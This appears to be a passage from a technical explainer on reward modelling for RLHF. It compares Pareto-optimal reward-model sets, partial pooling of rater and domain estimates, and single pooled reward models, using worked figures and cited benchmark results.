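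They tested the method on the combined helpfulness and harmlessness ratings that Siththaranjan and colleagues had used. The average score across the Pareto-optimal set was higher for the harmful answer in 17.6 percent of jailbreaks, compared with 25.1 percent for an ordinary reward model, but its agreement with human raters about helpfulness was about two points lower. Using a pessimistic score, the 10th percentile across the set, reduced the jailbreak figure to 15.0 percent. The best version of distributional preference learning did slightly better, at 13.4 percent.

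Each model in the set is a complete reward function, unlike a spread of scores for each response. One model could reward warnings in medical answers but not in code, and another could do the reverse. The set can therefore represent people whose trade-offs change with the domain in opposite ways. But the ratings don't show which of these people exist. If half the raters want warnings only in medicine and half only in code, the ratings split evenly in both domains, just as they would if half wanted warnings everywhere and half nowhere. Choosing the right model for a user requires some of that user's comparisons from both domains.

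### Ten comparisons per cell

Suppose 1,000 raters each work in 10 task domains. That makes 10,000 combinations of rater and domain, so 100,000 comparisons would average 10 per combination. Ten comparisons are far too few to train a separate reward model for each combination, and barely enough to estimate a single number, such as how much a rater minds serious errors in medical answers.

Partial pooling is a compromise between estimating each cell separately and giving every cell the same value. It moves each cell's estimate towards a shared mean:

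partially pooled estimate = ω × cell's own estimate + (1 − ω) × shared mean, with ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

Here τ² is the variance of the true values across cells, and V is the variance of the error in the cell's own estimate. *PEBS* (2026) notes that this weight is standard in hierarchical modelling, a family of methods for data that fall into groups.

In the figures used earlier, raters' true weights for an error have a standard deviation of 0.42 and a typical rater picks the error-free answer three quarters of the time, so the shared mean is about 1.10 on the reward-model scale. With 10 comparisons, V is about 0.53 and ω about 0.25. If a rater picks the error-free medical answer nine times out of ten, the cell's own estimate is 2.20, but the partially pooled estimate is 1.37. This lowers the predicted probability that the rater will choose the error-free answer from 90 percent to 80 percent.

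The next table gives the typical size of the error under each approach, if every comparison tests the rater's attitude to serious errors.

| Comparisons per cell | Separate estimates | Shared mean for everyone | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| 50 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.20 |

With 10 comparisons per cell, ignoring differences between raters and using the shared mean is much more accurate than estimating each cell separately. Separate estimates become more accurate than the shared mean only above about 30 comparisons. Partial pooling is best in every row, but with 10 comparisons it is only slightly more accurate than the shared mean. In practice, many comparisons wouldn't involve a serious error. If only one in five did, a cell with 10 comparisons would have two useful ones, and ω would fall to about 0.06.

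The developer can do better by choosing a more suitable mean for each cell. Each rater has 100 comparisons across all domains, and each domain has 10,000 across all raters, so a rater's general strictness and a domain's average standard are easier to estimate than any single cell. The model can combine these to predict each cell, then allow a small departure from the prediction. The developer can also estimate the typical size of these departures, because all 10,000 cells contribute to that estimate. The developer might therefore learn that raters differ in how their standards change between domains, but not how any particular rater's standards change.

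The rater differences that partial pooling can represent depend on which parameters the developer pools. *PEBS* pools two calibration settings per rater, a scale and a shift. The shift cancels when two responses are compared, and a positive scale changes only how far above 50% the model puts the probability that the rater will choose the higher-scoring response. These settings can therefore describe a hesitant rater but not one with opposite tastes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes models with a similar setting for each rater's consistency, and newer models that let this setting vary with the type of context. The newer models could represent a rater who is careful about code and careless about medicine, but representing a change in values would require partial pooling of the weights.

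### The case for one pooled model

A single pooled model uses all the data to estimate every parameter. In the example above, partial pooling reduced the typical error by only 0.06, which may not justify a more complicated system. Since the prompt usually reveals the domain, a flexible pooled model loses only the differences between people. It also works for new users, who have no rating history, and the developer doesn't have to store records of what named or pseudonymous raters think about medicine or politics.

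Pooled models have also performed well in several tests. On HelpSteer2, the single pooled score was more accurate than every alternative Shen and colleagues tried except the two versions of MiCRo. It also beat ArmoRM, a larger model with more detailed training labels. On Su and colleagues' creative writing test, the model trained on mixed data scored 67.7 percent and the distilled model scored 65.0 percent. None of the three specialist models covered creative writing, so the distilled model had no specialist in that task to learn from.

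*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) used one reward model to score both mathematics and chat prompts while training a language model. The language model kept its gains in mathematics and most of those in open-ended conversation. One reward model can therefore serve two very different domains, but this result doesn't show that its scores reflect different human standards in each.

Information about individual people has been harder to use than information about domains. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026), a language model judged responses no better with a description of the user than without one. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found that user profiles contain useful information but that models often fail to use it.

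However, average accuracy can hide differences that matter. Suppose raters' standards change in opposite directions between domains for only 4 percent of comparisons, and a pooled model gets half of those right. A model that got all of them right would be only two percentage points more accurate overall, even if those comparisons included the most dangerous medical errors.
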